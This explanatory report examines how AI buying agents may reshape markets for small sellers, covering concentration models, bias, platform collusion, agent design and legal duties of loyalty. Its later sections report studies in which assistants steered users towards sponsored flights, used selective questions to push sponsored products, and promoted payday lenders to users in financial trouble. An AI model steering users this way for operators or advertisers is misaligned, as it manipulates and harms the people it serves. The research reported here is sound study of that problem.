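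To measure how agents treat such businesses, researchers could list every plumber in a town and note which ones publish prices, take online bookings or use only a phone. They could then ask agents to arrange the same small repair and, with the plumbers' consent, record which plumbers each agent found and contacted, and how long it waited for an answer.

### From readable pages to sales

De Valois-Franklin and colleagues recorded no sales, and they say their results don't show that unclear terms cause disputes or losses. Their measurements therefore don't show whether small sellers are losing sales because of AI buying agents.

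The small sellers who complained about Amazon's Buy for Me had the opposite problem, because an agent had sent them orders they didn't want. Such stories are a poor guide to how common each problem is, because a seller notices an unwanted order but has no record of one that an agent placed elsewhere.

Platforms such as Shopify, Etsy and eBay could answer much of the question, since they know each merchant's size and the orders it receives. They would need to report shares as well as totals. Suppose small shops receive 30 of the first 100 orders that agents place, and 60 out of 300 a year later. A platform could truthfully advertise that small shops' orders from agents had doubled, but their share would have fallen from 30% to 20%. To tell whether agents were responsible, researchers would also need to know how small shops' share of purchases that people made themselves had changed, for the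 same kinds of goods.

Agents' orders are difficult to count when agents don't identify themselves, because a purchase an agent makes through someone's own browser looks much like any other. Payments may be easier to identify. Stripe's Link creates a one-time card when Muse buys something, so Stripe should be able to tell which of its payments came from an agent and which shops received them. AI companies could supply records of which sellers an agent read and rejected, which merchants can never see.

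A platform could also run an experiment by opening its shops to an agent in random order and comparing orders at the shops already added with orders at those still waiting. Because shops compete, this comparison can overstate the net gain. If a platform added half its florists and each gained ten orders a month, four of them taken from a florist still waiting, the gap between the two groups would be 14 orders per florist, but the net gain would be only six for each florist added. Adding whole towns at once would reduce the problem, since a florist in Leeds rarely takes orders from one in Bristol.

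## What theory predicts about market concentration

Until platforms publish such figures, forecasts of how buying agents will change market shares depend on economic models. A standard measure in these models is the concentration index, or Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of squared market shares. It is 1 for a monopoly and 1/*n* for *n* sellers of equal size. It also equals the probability that two randomly chosen purchases went to the same seller.

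In a hypothetical market with ten equally good sellers, agents either choose evenly or send 60% of their purchases to a favourite seller and split the rest equally among the other nine, which get about 4.4% each.

| How agents choose | Each favourite's share | Each other seller's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | – | 10% | 0.10 |
| One model, one favourite | 60% | 4.4% | 0.38 |
| Two equally used models, two favourites | 32.2% | 4.4% | 0.22 |
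| Ten equally used models, ten favourites | 10% | – | 0.10 |

In the second row, the index is 0.60² + 9 × 0.044² = 0.38. In the third row, each favourite gets 60% of one model's purchases and 4.4% of the other's, an average of 32.2%.

The agents in the last three rows are all equally biased, and the rows differ only in how much the agents' favourites overlap. With ten different favourites, the biases cancel out completely. Even a mild bias concentrates the market more than that if every agent shares it. If every agent sent just 30% of its purchases to the same seller, the index would be 0.14. A model's odd habit can matter far more to a seller than one shopper's, because the model may be choosing for millions of people.

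A model update can also redistribute sales suddenly. Suppose everyone uses one model, and a new version prefers seller B to seller A. A loses 93% of its sales as its share falls from 60% to 4.4%, but the concentration index stays at 0.38. Regulators who watched only the index would miss the change. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* recorded similar but smaller swings in the ACES mock shop when Google replaced one model version with another. The swing is more abrupt when more buyers move to the new version at once.

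### Do different models have different favourites?

A second model lowers the index to 0.22 only if it favours a different seller. One reason to doubt that it would is that many agents rely on LLMs with similar training data and many of the same design features (*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026).

In Ezaki and colleagues' simulated freight market, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose among the same 20 carriers, and all favoured the same one on the first day. It was the cheapest of the highly reliable established carriers, so it was a sensible choice. With OpenAI's model, the first-day concentration index averaged 0.31, or 0.11 when the agents could see each carrier's remaining capacity. The index would be 0.05 if all 20 carriers had equal shares of the market.

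The ACES models, by contrast, differed widely in the market shares they gave the same products. Perhaps models agree when one offer stands out on price and reliability, but diverge when the choice depends on incidental details such as page position.

Concentration also depends on the length of the list each agent sees. In the freight market, it rose steeply with two of the three companies' models once each agent saw more than about ten carriers. Much of this is because a longer list is more likely to include the favourite carrier. If each agent sees three carriers drawn at random from 20, the favourite appears on only 15% of the lists. A platform could therefore spread sales by giving agents different shortlists, although some buyers would then never see the best offer.

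Researchers call this kind of uniformity algorithmic monoculture, after farms that plant a single crop, and they disagree about how much harm it does. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which deals mainly with hiring, casts doubt on the idea that it makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the total welfare lost when firms that are each hiring one person rely on the same ranking. But a candidate who takes one job is no longer available for the next, and many product markets have no such limit.

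### How an early disadvantage could last

Laurito and colleagues describe two ways in which a preference for AI-written text could harm people over time. In the more conservative scenario, AI systems remain assistants, and sellers must pay for AI writing help, a cost called the "gate tax", or lose business. Even those who pay are worse off. If 100 sellers each spend $20 a month on AI writing and their total sales stay the same, together they spend $24,000 a year without gaining any sales as a group. The tax depends on the price of good writing help and on whether sellers have the skills and contacts to use it.

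In the second scenario, which Laurito and colleagues call speculative, only AI agents and firms with their own closed models can use the best text generation. Their agents prefer one another's offers and gradually stop trading with everyone else. This prediction holds only if ordinary sellers remain unable to use the best models.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar separation without assuming any bias. In its model, a fixed amount of money circulates among traders, who each divide their spending between others' products and their own. Suppose a trader gets 1 unit of benefit per dollar from its own products and 1.8 from a partner's. If both spend everything on each other, each holds half the money on average, so the trader gets 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. If the trader stops buying from the partner while the partner continues, it ends up with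 all the money and gets 1 from its own products. It therefore stops, even though the partner's products are better.

Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI agents and two less capable humans. If every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI agent than from either human, no money passes between the AI agents and the humans in any equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone). The proof depends heavily on the stock of money being fixed and on traders caring how much they accumulate. The model also doesn't distinguish between kinds of product, so the humans can't specialise in what they do relatively well, which is the usual reason unequal partners trade.

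Even without complete separation, small losses might compound. Laurito and colleagues suggest that lost sales would limit people's access to capital and that AI agents would form networks with one another. They suggest the resulting gaps could then become an accurate reason to avoid human sellers. Their argument draws on *Race Discrimination* (2020), in which Lang and Kahn-Lang Spitzer argue that disparities in one area of life can contribute to discrimination in others.

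Whether a disadvantage accumulates depends on how strongly past sales affect new ones. It grows when a seller's share of new sales is smaller than its share of whatever attracts them, such as reviews. Suppose a newcomer has 100 reviews and an otherwise identical rival has 1,000. Going by the ACES results, the newcomer would win about 28% of Claude Sonnet 4's choices between them and 15% of GPT-4.1's. Since it starts with 9% of the reviews, its share of reviews would rise and the gap would slowly close, if both sellers' customers are equally likely to leave a review. If the rival were as dominant as the known brand in the skincare lists, the gap would never close.

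### Would competition remove the bias?

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1957 that competition works against discrimination. An employer with a "taste for discrimination" gives up profit to indulge it, so competition should drive discrimination out of the market in the long run (Black 1999, *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination*). Becker did not expect it to vanish entirely, since some employers will accept lower profits, although the lost profit limits how much they discriminate (Essential Scholars 2023).

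The same reasoning applies to a firm that buys through an agent. Suppose a café's agent buys cups at $100 a box from a seller with an AI-written listing and passes over identical cups at $95 because a person wrote their listing. A rival café with an unbiased agent saves $5 a box and can charge less for coffee, which gives the first café a reason to change its agent.

Competition can discourage the bias only if the bias leaves the buyer worse off. If both boxes cost $95, the café loses nothing by always choosing the AI-written listing, so competition gives it no reason to stop. Many of the experiments found bias between equal offers like these.

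The buyer must also be under competitive pressure. Hirata and Soares write in *Competition and the Racial Wage Gap* that Becker's theory implies discrimination survives only where firms earn economic rents, or profits above what they need to stay in business. Households don't face this pressure, because overpaying for toothpaste doesn't put them out of business. A household might switch to a better agent if it noticed the loss, but in Anthropic's office market, people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice they were getting worse deals.

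Finally, the argument needs some buyers without the bias. If every café uses the same model, no rival picks up the cheaper cups.

Later economists showed that discrimination can last even when employers have only a slight preference for it. Lang, Manove and Dickens (2004), in *Racial Discrimination in Labor Markets with Posted Wage Offers*, model a market where each firm advertises one job at a fixed wage and each worker applies for one job. A firm can't offer different wages to black and white workers, and if it has applicants of both races, it hires a white one. Black workers therefore take jobs that pay too little to attract white workers.

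The published formulas show how large the gap can become. If a worker produces *v* and firms that hire white workers get *r* white applicants each on average, then

wage = *v* · *r* / (*e*^*r* − 1)

expected income = *v* · *e*^(−*r*)

Expected income is lower than the wage because some applicants don't get a job. With one applicant per firm on average, the wage is 58% of *v* and expected income is 37% of *v*. White workers therefore ignore any job that pays 37% of *v* or less, so a firm that attracts only black workers can pay no more than that. Black workers then earn at least a third less per job. This holds even if employers would pay nothing extra for a white worker and favour white applicants only to break ties.

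Some online markets resemble this one. Suppose a client posts a logo job for a fixed $500, and the client's agent breaks ties in favour of AI-written proposals. Designers who write their own proposals might give up on such jobs and apply for $300 ones instead. The comparison holds only if designers can't undercut one another and can apply for just a few jobs. In an ordinary shop, a seller who keeps losing ties can cut the price and survive, though with a thinner profit margin than its rival. In the skincare tests, a discount of roughly 10% let the unknown brand win most of the time.

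Other models are based on the time it takes to find a trading partner. A seller who has lost several customers because of biased agents may accept poor terms from the next customer, even an unbiased one. In their review *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, Lang and Lehmann (2011) conclude that such models can produce lasting racial wage gaps without widespread strong prejudice, but that no existing model explains the gap in unemployment rates. If agents make it quick to find another customer, this disadvantage should shrink, unless the next customer's agent runs on the same AI model.

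### Cheap search and free rewriting

Buying agents could also help small sellers by finding them. Guo and colleagues model a market with three products, two of which are sold on a platform. Without AI, shoppers never see the third. When an AI system can reach all three, the third product's seller goes from no sales to a profit, whether the system draws up a shortlist or chooses for the shopper. The model makes the strong assumptions that the AI system knows what each shopper wants and ranks every product correctly. Even then, a shortlisting assistant can lead both sellers on the platform to raise their prices if theirs are the two better products.

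Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, show how cheap search can rescue a seller that buyers have given up on. In the simplest version of their model, a buyer pays *c* to check whether a seller can meet a need worth *V* at price *P*. The check is worthwhile only if the buyer believes that the chance of a good fit is greater than

*c* / (*V* − *P*)

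Suppose a job is worth $100 to the buyer and costs $60, and a phone call takes $10 worth of time. The buyer calls only sellers with more than a 25% chance of being suitable. If an agent can make the same enquiry for $1, the threshold falls to 2.5%. If a seller's first few enquiries happened to go badly, its estimated chance of being suitable might drop below 25%, and then nobody would call again and discover the mistake. With a 2.5% threshold, the seller would get many more enquiries before buyers ruled it out.

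Lucier and colleagues prove that cheaper search improves what the market learns in the long run and leaves consumers better off, if buyers keep checking the same things. Checking more things is riskier. Suppose agents start asking caterers about both dietary needs and free dates, but the platform records only that a caterer "didn't fit". Later agents can't tell a caterer who was fully booked from one who can't cook vegan food, and may abandon a good business. In a special case of the model where one fee covers all the checks, recording the result of each check removes the problem.

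*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) also predicts that lower search costs will intensify competition. But Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) note in *The Coasean Singularity?* that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, which largely didn't happen. They warn that firms may respond to agents by making their prices harder to compare.

Cheap AI could also remove the disadvantage some sellers have because of how their listings are worded. If every seller can have a listing rewritten for almost nothing, AI-written prose no longer gives any of them an advantage, and the gate tax falls to the few minutes the rewrite takes.

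This works only if a cheap rewrite is good enough. In the paired-text experiment, LLMs chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 89% of the time, but GPT-3.5's only 66%. If preferences combine as they do in the logit formula for the mock shop, GPT-4's description would beat GPT-3.5's in about 81% of choices. A seller using last year's free model might then still lose to one who pays for the newest. Nobody has tested whether current models distinguish between descriptions in this way. Sellers with equal wording would also still differ in other ways. When all nine unknown skincare brands copied the same sales claim, the agents went back to choosing the familiar brand.

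### Sellers, platforms or agent providers

A market can look competitive among sellers and still depend on very few intermediaries. Suppose agents buy equally often from 1,000 shops. One platform hosts 700 of them and another hosts 300, and three companies' agents place 50%, 30% and 20% of the orders.

| Level of the market | HHI |
|---|---|
| Shops | 0.001 |
| Hosted commerce platforms | 0.58 |
| Agent providers | 0.38 |

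Among sellers, concentration requires shared favourites that can keep up with demand, which the favourite freight carriers could not.

Hosted platforms could gain power by making small shops readable to AI agents. If a shop earns an extra $500 a month because its platform sends product data to agents, the platform could raise its fee by almost that much, and so keep most of the benefit, before the shop had a reason to leave. This holds only if the shop has no equally good way to reach agents on its own. Agents that can use any ordinary website would weaken the platform's position, as would a rival platform that offered the same connection for less.

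In the model by Guo and colleagues, a large retail platform earns commission only on products it hosts, so it gets nothing when its AI system sends a shopper elsewhere. Even with the best design, the platform can earn less with AI than without it. Such a platform would have a motive to keep agents out, although the model doesn't include that option.

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent by who provides them. A "bowling-shoe" agent comes from the shopping platform itself, much as a bowling alley lends out shoes. It needs little setup and has access to the platform's own data, but it may steer shoppers towards what the platform wants to sell and is hard to take elsewhere. A "bring-your-own" agent works for the user across many sites and can compare them, but platforms may slow or block it. Fradkin, one of the five economists who wrote the analysis, works for Amazon, which has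 an interest in this question.

Small sellers outside a large platform would probably prefer shoppers to bring their own agents, because a platform's agent may never consider them. But Shahidi and colleagues expect that some of these agents may be free and supported by advertising, which could give the companies that provide them a reason to steer shoppers too. And if most shoppers bring agents that run on the same model, sales can concentrate as they do in the ten-seller example.

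The number of agent providers that survive depends partly on whether they need to build their own models. Training a large model costs a lot before it earns anything. Shahidi and colleagues predict that if successful providers must own their models, the market for agents will become about as concentrated as the market for models. If providers can rent models on fair terms, many more could compete.

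Shahidi, quoted in LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, says either kind of agent could win. He expects the outcome to depend on what firms build, which agents they admit and what access regulators protect, and says these decisions will be "hard to reverse once defaults are set".

### When platforms and sellers exploit the same agent

A platform could also profit from the biases of agents that it doesn't own. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulates a platform, six sellers and one shopping agent. The platform decides how much sellers' payments affect the ranking, which products get a badge, and whether to place a decoy to make another product look better. The sellers decide how much to pay and how heavily to tailor their descriptions to the agent.

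The agent is a formula, not a real LLM. It scores each product as

*U* = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias

and picks products with higher scores more often, using the same logit rule as the mock-shop analysis. The bias term adds 0.90 for a place in the top three, a further 0.40 for first place and 1.20 for a badge. It also rewards tailored descriptions, especially near the top of the list. Affonso based these values on published studies of LLMs and people, including the ACES results.

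The platform and sellers learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without communicating. Affonso measures buyers' benefit as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, and averages the results of 100 runs.

| Who learns | Buyers' average gain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ranking by quality, honest descriptions) | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
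| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When both sides learn, buyers lose more than twice the 17.4% they would lose if the two effects just added up, because the platform sells the positions where tailored descriptions work best. Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion. It is "vertical" because a platform and its sellers are at different stages of the same sale, and "tacit" because they never agree to anything. Competition law usually targets agreements, so it may not cover this behaviour.

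Whether the sellers' tactics do harm depends largely on the platform's ranking. When payments counted for up to 67% of the ranking, tailored descriptions left buyers slightly better off, because better sellers could afford more of them. Buyers lost 69% when the ranking was based on payments alone. Affonso concludes that harm begins only when a platform ignores quality altogether, but tested nothing between 67% and 100%, so it may begin earlier.

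The size of the loss depends on the assumption that the agent gives quality and price very little weight. With the published weights, the best product's score for quality and price is only 0.054 higher than the worst's, while being ranked first adds 1.30. An agent with these weights but no biases would choose almost at random, and buyers would gain about 0.14 on average, less than they get when both sides exploit the agent. The 37% loss therefore mostly measures the effect of a platform no longer ranking by quality when the agent follows the ranking. The ACES agents gave much more weight to price and ratings. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the extra harm from combining the two sides' tactics fell from 19.7 to 10.6 percentage points. In a test with an agent that judged only quality and price, it was 0.7 points.

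The simulated platform also earns money only from sellers' payments for position, and shoppers can't leave it. A real platform that gave bad advice might lose customers to a competitor, or to an agent that compares several platforms. Affonso's prediction is therefore most plausible where agents follow the order of a list, sellers can buy their place in it, and shoppers have no other platform to use.

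## What a buying agent should be built to pursue

The agent in Affonso's simulation served buyers badly because its score gave badges and list positions far more weight than quality and price. An agent built for the buyer would rank offers by what the buyer can expect to gain:

expected gain = *V* − *P* − *s* − *q* · *L*

*V* is what the good is worth to the buyer and *P* is the stated price. The search cost *s* covers any further searching, including tokens and delay. If the terms are unclear, *q* is the chance that they hide something bad and *L* is the loss to the buyer if they do.

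### What an unclear offer is worth

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle. One charges $50 and states all its terms. The other charges $45, but its page costs the agent $0.10 more to read and leaves open a further $20 charge. The kettle is worth the same from either shop, so the agent needs to compare only the expected costs.

| Chance of the hidden charge | Buy the clear offer | Buy the unclear offer | Ask first |
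|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50.00 | $47.10 | $45.80 |
| 30% | $50.00 | $51.10 | $46.80 |

If the chance is 10%, the unclear offer costs 45 + 0.10 + 0.10 × 20 = $47.10 on average, and the agent should take it. An agent that avoided every unclear offer would spend $2.90 more than necessary here, on average. If the chance is 30%, the clear offer is cheaper on average. The two offers cost the same on average when the chance is 24.5%.

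The last column assumes that a question costs $0.20, that the seller answers truthfully, and that the agent buys the clear offer if there is a charge. Asking is the cheapest option in both rows. In the 30% row, it also lets the seller make the sale seven times in ten instead of never.

Sellers don't always reply, but even if this one answered only half the time and the agent otherwise bought the clear offer, asking would still cost just $48.55 at a 30% risk. The calculation changes if the buyer needs the kettle today and the reply takes until tomorrow. At many online shops, though, the agent can find out without asking, by adding the kettle to a basket and checking the total before it pays.

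An agent can't rely on averages when the buyer has set a firm limit. If the limit is $60, even a 10% chance of paying $65 breaks the instruction, so the agent has to ask the seller, check the basket or go back to the buyer. The agent also needs evidence for its estimate of *q*, because if it assumes 30% when the true figure is 10%, it will keep rejecting a good shop.

### The buyer, the sellers and the market

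The formula has no term for who wrote a listing or how big the seller is. These traits should count only if they change one of its terms. If small shops failed to deliver 3% of orders and large ones 1%, and each failure cost the buyer $20, the agent should penalise a small shop's offer by only 40 cents.

The formula also leaves ties, and the simplest objective, loyalty to the buyer alone, doesn't settle them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues for training agents to be loyal to the person they act for, except where that would break the law. Loyalty goes beyond helpfulness, because an agent can follow a buyer's directions efficiently and still not get them the full benefit. The best argument for pursuing loyalty alone is that any further aim gives the company behind the agent some discretion over other people's money, and a buyer would struggle to tell a public-spirited purchase from a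 bad one. But a perfectly loyal agent may choose the same seller in every tie, as happened with the known skincare brands.

A designer could add a duty not to sort sellers by traits that make no difference to the buyer, such as prose style. The buyer would lose almost nothing, since breaking a tie at random leaves them no worse off. The duty could also protect the buyer, because a bias that breaks ties can also outweigh real differences, as when agents chose worse products from websites they favoured. Traits that carry a little information are harder to handle. An agent that knows only that a shop is small might reasonably apply the 40-cent handicap. But if the handicap would decide the sale and the agent can easily look up that shop's own delivery record, it should check the record, which is better evidence and fairer to the seller.

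Agents could also look after the market as a whole, for instance by making trial purchases from new sellers so that buyers keep a choice. If 5% of purchases were trials and each cost 50 cents more, the average extra cost would be 2.5 cents per purchase. On a $50 product, buyers would recover that if the added competition lowered prices by 0.05%. Individual buyers have no reason to contribute, because they would get the lower price anyway, and this is an argument for building the trials into agents. Nobody knows whether a 5% share would keep a new seller in business.

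| Objective | Cost to the buyer | Consent | How sellers could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty alone | None | The request implies it | Invent evidence of quality |
| Loyalty, without sorting by irrelevant traits | None in a tie, a little for extra checks | Most buyers would probably agree | Also open duplicate shops to win more ties |
| Concern for the market | Some worse purchases | The buyer has to opt in | Also pose as a newcomer |

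Someone who asks for the best kettle has not agreed to pay extra to support a rival kettle-maker. *AI Agents and the Law* criticises a developer whose own idea of harmlessness overrides loyalty to the user, and the same objection would apply to secret trial purchases. A setting such as "spend up to 1% more to try new shops" would avoid this objection.

Duplicate shops are a serious weakness of random choice. Suppose an agent picks at random among ten equally good sellers, and one of them opens ten more shops under other names. That seller now has 11 of the 20 names, so its chance of being picked rises from 10% to 55%. An agent would have to count owners instead of names, perhaps using the identity checks that payment companies already make.

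The best default seems to be an agent that is loyal to the buyer and must not sort sellers by irrelevant traits. This removes most of the unfairness at almost no cost, whereas trial purchases spend the buyer's money on a benefit that is still speculative.

### Fair exposure

People who study recommender systems have faced a similar problem. A system that ranks songs or films can turn a tiny difference in score into an enormous difference in audience, because most people look only at the top of the list. Fair-exposure methods guarantee each producer some share of attention, then find the ranking that serves users best within that guarantee.

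For a buying agent, let *G*(*i*) be the buyer's expected gain from seller *i*, *G*\* the gain from the best seller, and *p*(*i*) the chance that the agent buys from *i*. The agent chooses the probabilities to minimise the buyer's expected loss:

loss = Σ *p*(*i*) · (*G*\* − *G*(*i*))

subject to a minimum *p*(*i*) for every seller whose offer is close enough to the best. Suppose five sellers offer gains of $10.00, $9.80, $9.70, $9.60 and $7.00, and each seller within 50 cents of the best must get at least 10% of purchases. The best seller then gets 70% and the next three get 10% each, for an average loss of 9 cents. Extending the guarantee to the fifth seller would raise the loss to 39 cents, which is hard to justify to the buyer.

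The 50-cent margin would weaken price competition, because a seller could raise its price until its offer was 49 cents worse than the best one and still keep its guaranteed share. A margin that matches the agent's own uncertainty would be safer. If the agent can't distinguish offers that differ by less than 10 cents, it loses little by choosing between them at random.

Fair exposure is even cheaper when it applies to which offers an agent reads instead of which it buys. An agent that reads five offers could reserve one place for a seller that its provider's agents have rarely read. If reading an offer costs 10 cents, the buyer can lose at most 10 cents, because the agent still buys the best offer it finds, and sometimes that will be the extra one. This also reaches sellers that no agent ever looks at. However, someone would have to count how often each seller is read across many buyers. The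 obvious candidate is the agent's provider, which would gain even more influence over which sellers get seen.

### Turning the aim into software

Prompts did little to remove position bias in the mock shop, so a developer would do better to put these protections into the software around the model.

That software can copy every offer into one format, marking missing facts "unknown", before the model compares them. In *Advertising to Agents*, labelled fields made one small model much less sensitive to order, cutting the gap between the two places in the list from 71 points to 20. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on assistants that a booking site had told to favour certain airlines. They added a sentence to the traveller's request, asking for a neutral table of every flight and then the cheapest acceptable one. Across ten open models, recommendations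 of the favoured airlines' more expensive flights fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. But asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight, without a table, cut them to 2.4%, so most of the gain probably came from telling the model what the buyer wanted. A table also needs room for unusual facts, such as a bookbinder's offer of free repairs for life, or they will be left out of the comparison.

Shuffling the offers once makes position bias fairer to sellers over many purchases, but it doesn't help a buyer whose agent picks whichever offer comes first. The agent can serve that buyer better by comparing the offers in several orders. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems* (2023) found that repeating the ranking and combining the results reduced position bias in the models of the time. If an agent's answer changes with the order, it has no firm preference and should look more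 closely or treat the offers as tied. A fixed correction would not work as well, because models differ in which positions they favour. In *Advertising to Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time, while the other models chose it at least 80% of the time.

The agent can give slow sellers a chance by asking for quotes, setting a deadline and comparing those that arrive in time. It can use the buyer's formula to set the deadline. If the agent holds a $50 offer and sees a 20% chance that a florist who hasn't replied will be $5 cheaper, waiting is worth $1, and the agent should wait if the delay costs the buyer less than that. Sellers could respond with offers that expire in a minute, so the agent needs a rule against being rushed. No published study seems to have tested whether deadlines reduce first-proposal bias.

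Choosing at random among suitable options worked well for tool selection. A shopping agent should choose at random only among offers it can't tell apart on price, quality and risk, and this version still needs to be tested.

Agents should also tell buyers which sellers they could not read. A one-line note, such as "I compared four florists, but two others' websites blocked me", would let the buyer phone those two. At present, the buyer may assume that the agent considered every seller. Such notes would also show providers which kinds of seller their agents miss. This kind of reporting also appears to be untested.

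Finally, a provider can audit an agent by rewriting old offers and running the choice again. Suppose the provider takes 500 past purchases, rewrites the listings without changing any facts, and finds that the agent switches seller in 60 cases. If the agent also switches in 20 cases when rerun on the original listings, wording probably accounts for about 40 of the switches, or 8% of purchases. Swapping the sellers' names would test for favouritism between brands, and raising one price, as Buecheler and colleagues did, would show how much the bias costs. Researchers have used all of these methods in experiments, so a provider could adopt them as routine checks.

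### Agents that somebody else pays

Even a well-designed buying agent can serve someone other than its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may pursue alongside its user's. This conflict of interest needs a different remedy from unintended bias. Removing a model's bias towards AI-written prose achieves little if its operator has instructed it to promote sponsored products.

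*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, encouraged the models to favour airlines that paid the company commission, but did not require it. Each model chose between a sponsored flight and one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended it to well-off users 64% of the time and to poorer users 49% of the time. All of these models have since had successors.

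The assistants did not seem to weigh their operator's profit. When Maier and colleagues varied the commission on GPT-3.5 from 1% to 20%, the rate moved by at most 7 points, but raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 moved it by about 80 points. The exact rates also depend on the judge. Three AI judges put the sponsored share at 47%, 65% and 71% for the same replies.

The agent's instructions also matter. *Advertising to Agents* reports that a 2026 paper by Wadi and Ma, *Whom do AI agents work for?*, found that agents treat sponsored listings differently depending on whom the system prompt says they serve. That could explain why agents shopping for a buyer in the mock shop penalised sponsored products, while booking assistants working for a company recommended them.

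A buying agent can steer people without saying anything false. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested a shopping agent that asks questions before making a recommendation. When the agent chose questions that would favour the sponsored product, it recommended that product in 28 of 40 cases, up from 16 with neutral questions. The change made 12 recommendations worse and none better, though the agent never exceeded a budget. The shoppers were simulated, and the sample is small. In *CAVEAT*, too, every price and product fact was accurate, and the shops steered agents only through the order, prominence and timing of information. An audit for false claims or overspending would have found nothing wrong in either study.

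Human shoppers are also easy to steer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 people choosing e-books, a fifth of which were secretly sponsored. The main result, as given in *TourMart* (Liu, 2026), is that people chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time when they shopped through a chatbot built to promote those books, compared with 22.4% with ordinary search. Most did not notice the steering. Asking the buyer to approve each purchase is therefore a weak safeguard when the agent also supplies the reasons for buying.

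Liu's own work offers a way to measure steering by travel agents. A simulated traveller considers the same package twice, once with a message from an agent told to maximise commission and once with a bare statement of the facts. The traveller accepts if

(*u* − *p*) + *m* ≥ *τ* · *b*

where *u* is the package's value, *p* its price and *b* the traveller's budget. *τ* is the share of the budget that the traveller wants to gain from the deal, and *m* is the effect of the message, capped at 5% of the budget. Take a traveller with $1,000 who wants a gain of at least $100. A package with a gain of $80 fails on the facts, but a message worth $25 to the traveller sells it.

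With one model as the traveller, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points, a net gain of 11 acceptances among 143 packages. With another, the rise was 3.5 points, and Liu needed a larger sample to rule out chance. Liu chose packages close to the point where a traveller would change their mind, so the effect on all bookings would be smaller. The bare statement had no sales language, so part of the effect may come from the pitch itself rather than the commission. Liu presents the method as a way to audit a particular company's agent, not to estimate the effect on real travellers.

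Users can protect themselves to some extent. GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26% when an operator's prompt told it to serve only the customer, but they fell to zero when the traveller asked for a table of the options and the cheapest flight. The traveller has to know to ask, though, and some users won't be in a position to compare. In another of Maier and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted payday lenders to users in financial trouble in all 200 trials.

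### A legal duty of loyalty

Lawyers and estate agents already owe their clients a duty of loyalty, and several writers want a similar duty for AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that a general duty of loyalty would protect users who don't know about a conflict of interest, and spare users from writing long instructions to cover every case. It also warns that the existing legal duty is hard to transfer to software.

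Genasci Smith, Wu and King (*Designing Loyalty*, 2026) would place the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, since software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. These companies would have to disclose commercial ties, avoid materially harming users by steering them towards the companies' own products or partners, use data from a task only for that task unless the user consents, and get approval for certain high-stakes actions. They argue that disclosure alone isn't enough, because users can't see the options an agent rejected, and that private lawsuits aren't enough either. If an agent overcharges a million people by $5 each, the total is $5 million, but no individual has much reason to sue.

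Their proposal would begin with regulated fields such as health and finance, so it might not reach ordinary shopping for some time. It would also do little for sellers. If an agent always favoured its operator's partner when sellers matched on price and quality, it would not materially harm the buyer. Protecting the other sellers would require either the further duty not to sort by irrelevant traits or competition law.

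US authorities had not settled their approach by August 2026. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer and competition regulator, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and that its guidelines require endorsers to disclose connections that might affect their credibility. Its 2024 AI cases concerned exaggerated marketing, and it remains unclear how the FTC will treat agents. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, from June 2026, would require providers to register with the FTC and forbid agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense. In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act already bars designated platforms from favouring their own offerings. Liu notes that EU, US and Chinese rules all name harms such as deception and manipulation, but none gives a company a way to measure whether its agent causes them.

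Britain's Small Business Commissioner has addressed the sellers' side more directly by warning that agents may exclude small firms, though the warning is not a rule.

### Remedies outside the agent

Even a perfectly loyal agent can't buy from a shop it can't reach, but open standards could help. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) calls for open interoperability standards and public access to capable models that the big platforms don't own, so that people can use agents they control. *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, also recommends interoperability, along with audits and measures to stop dominant firms from shutting out rivals.

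Work on identity standards has begun. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. In April, LaMontagne reports, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication, announced two working groups with Google and Mastercard on payments by agents. Genasci Smith and colleagues want credentials that would let a merchant verify who the user is, who runs the agent and what the user has authorised. If such a standard is expensive to adopt, it will mostly help shops whose platform adopts it for them.

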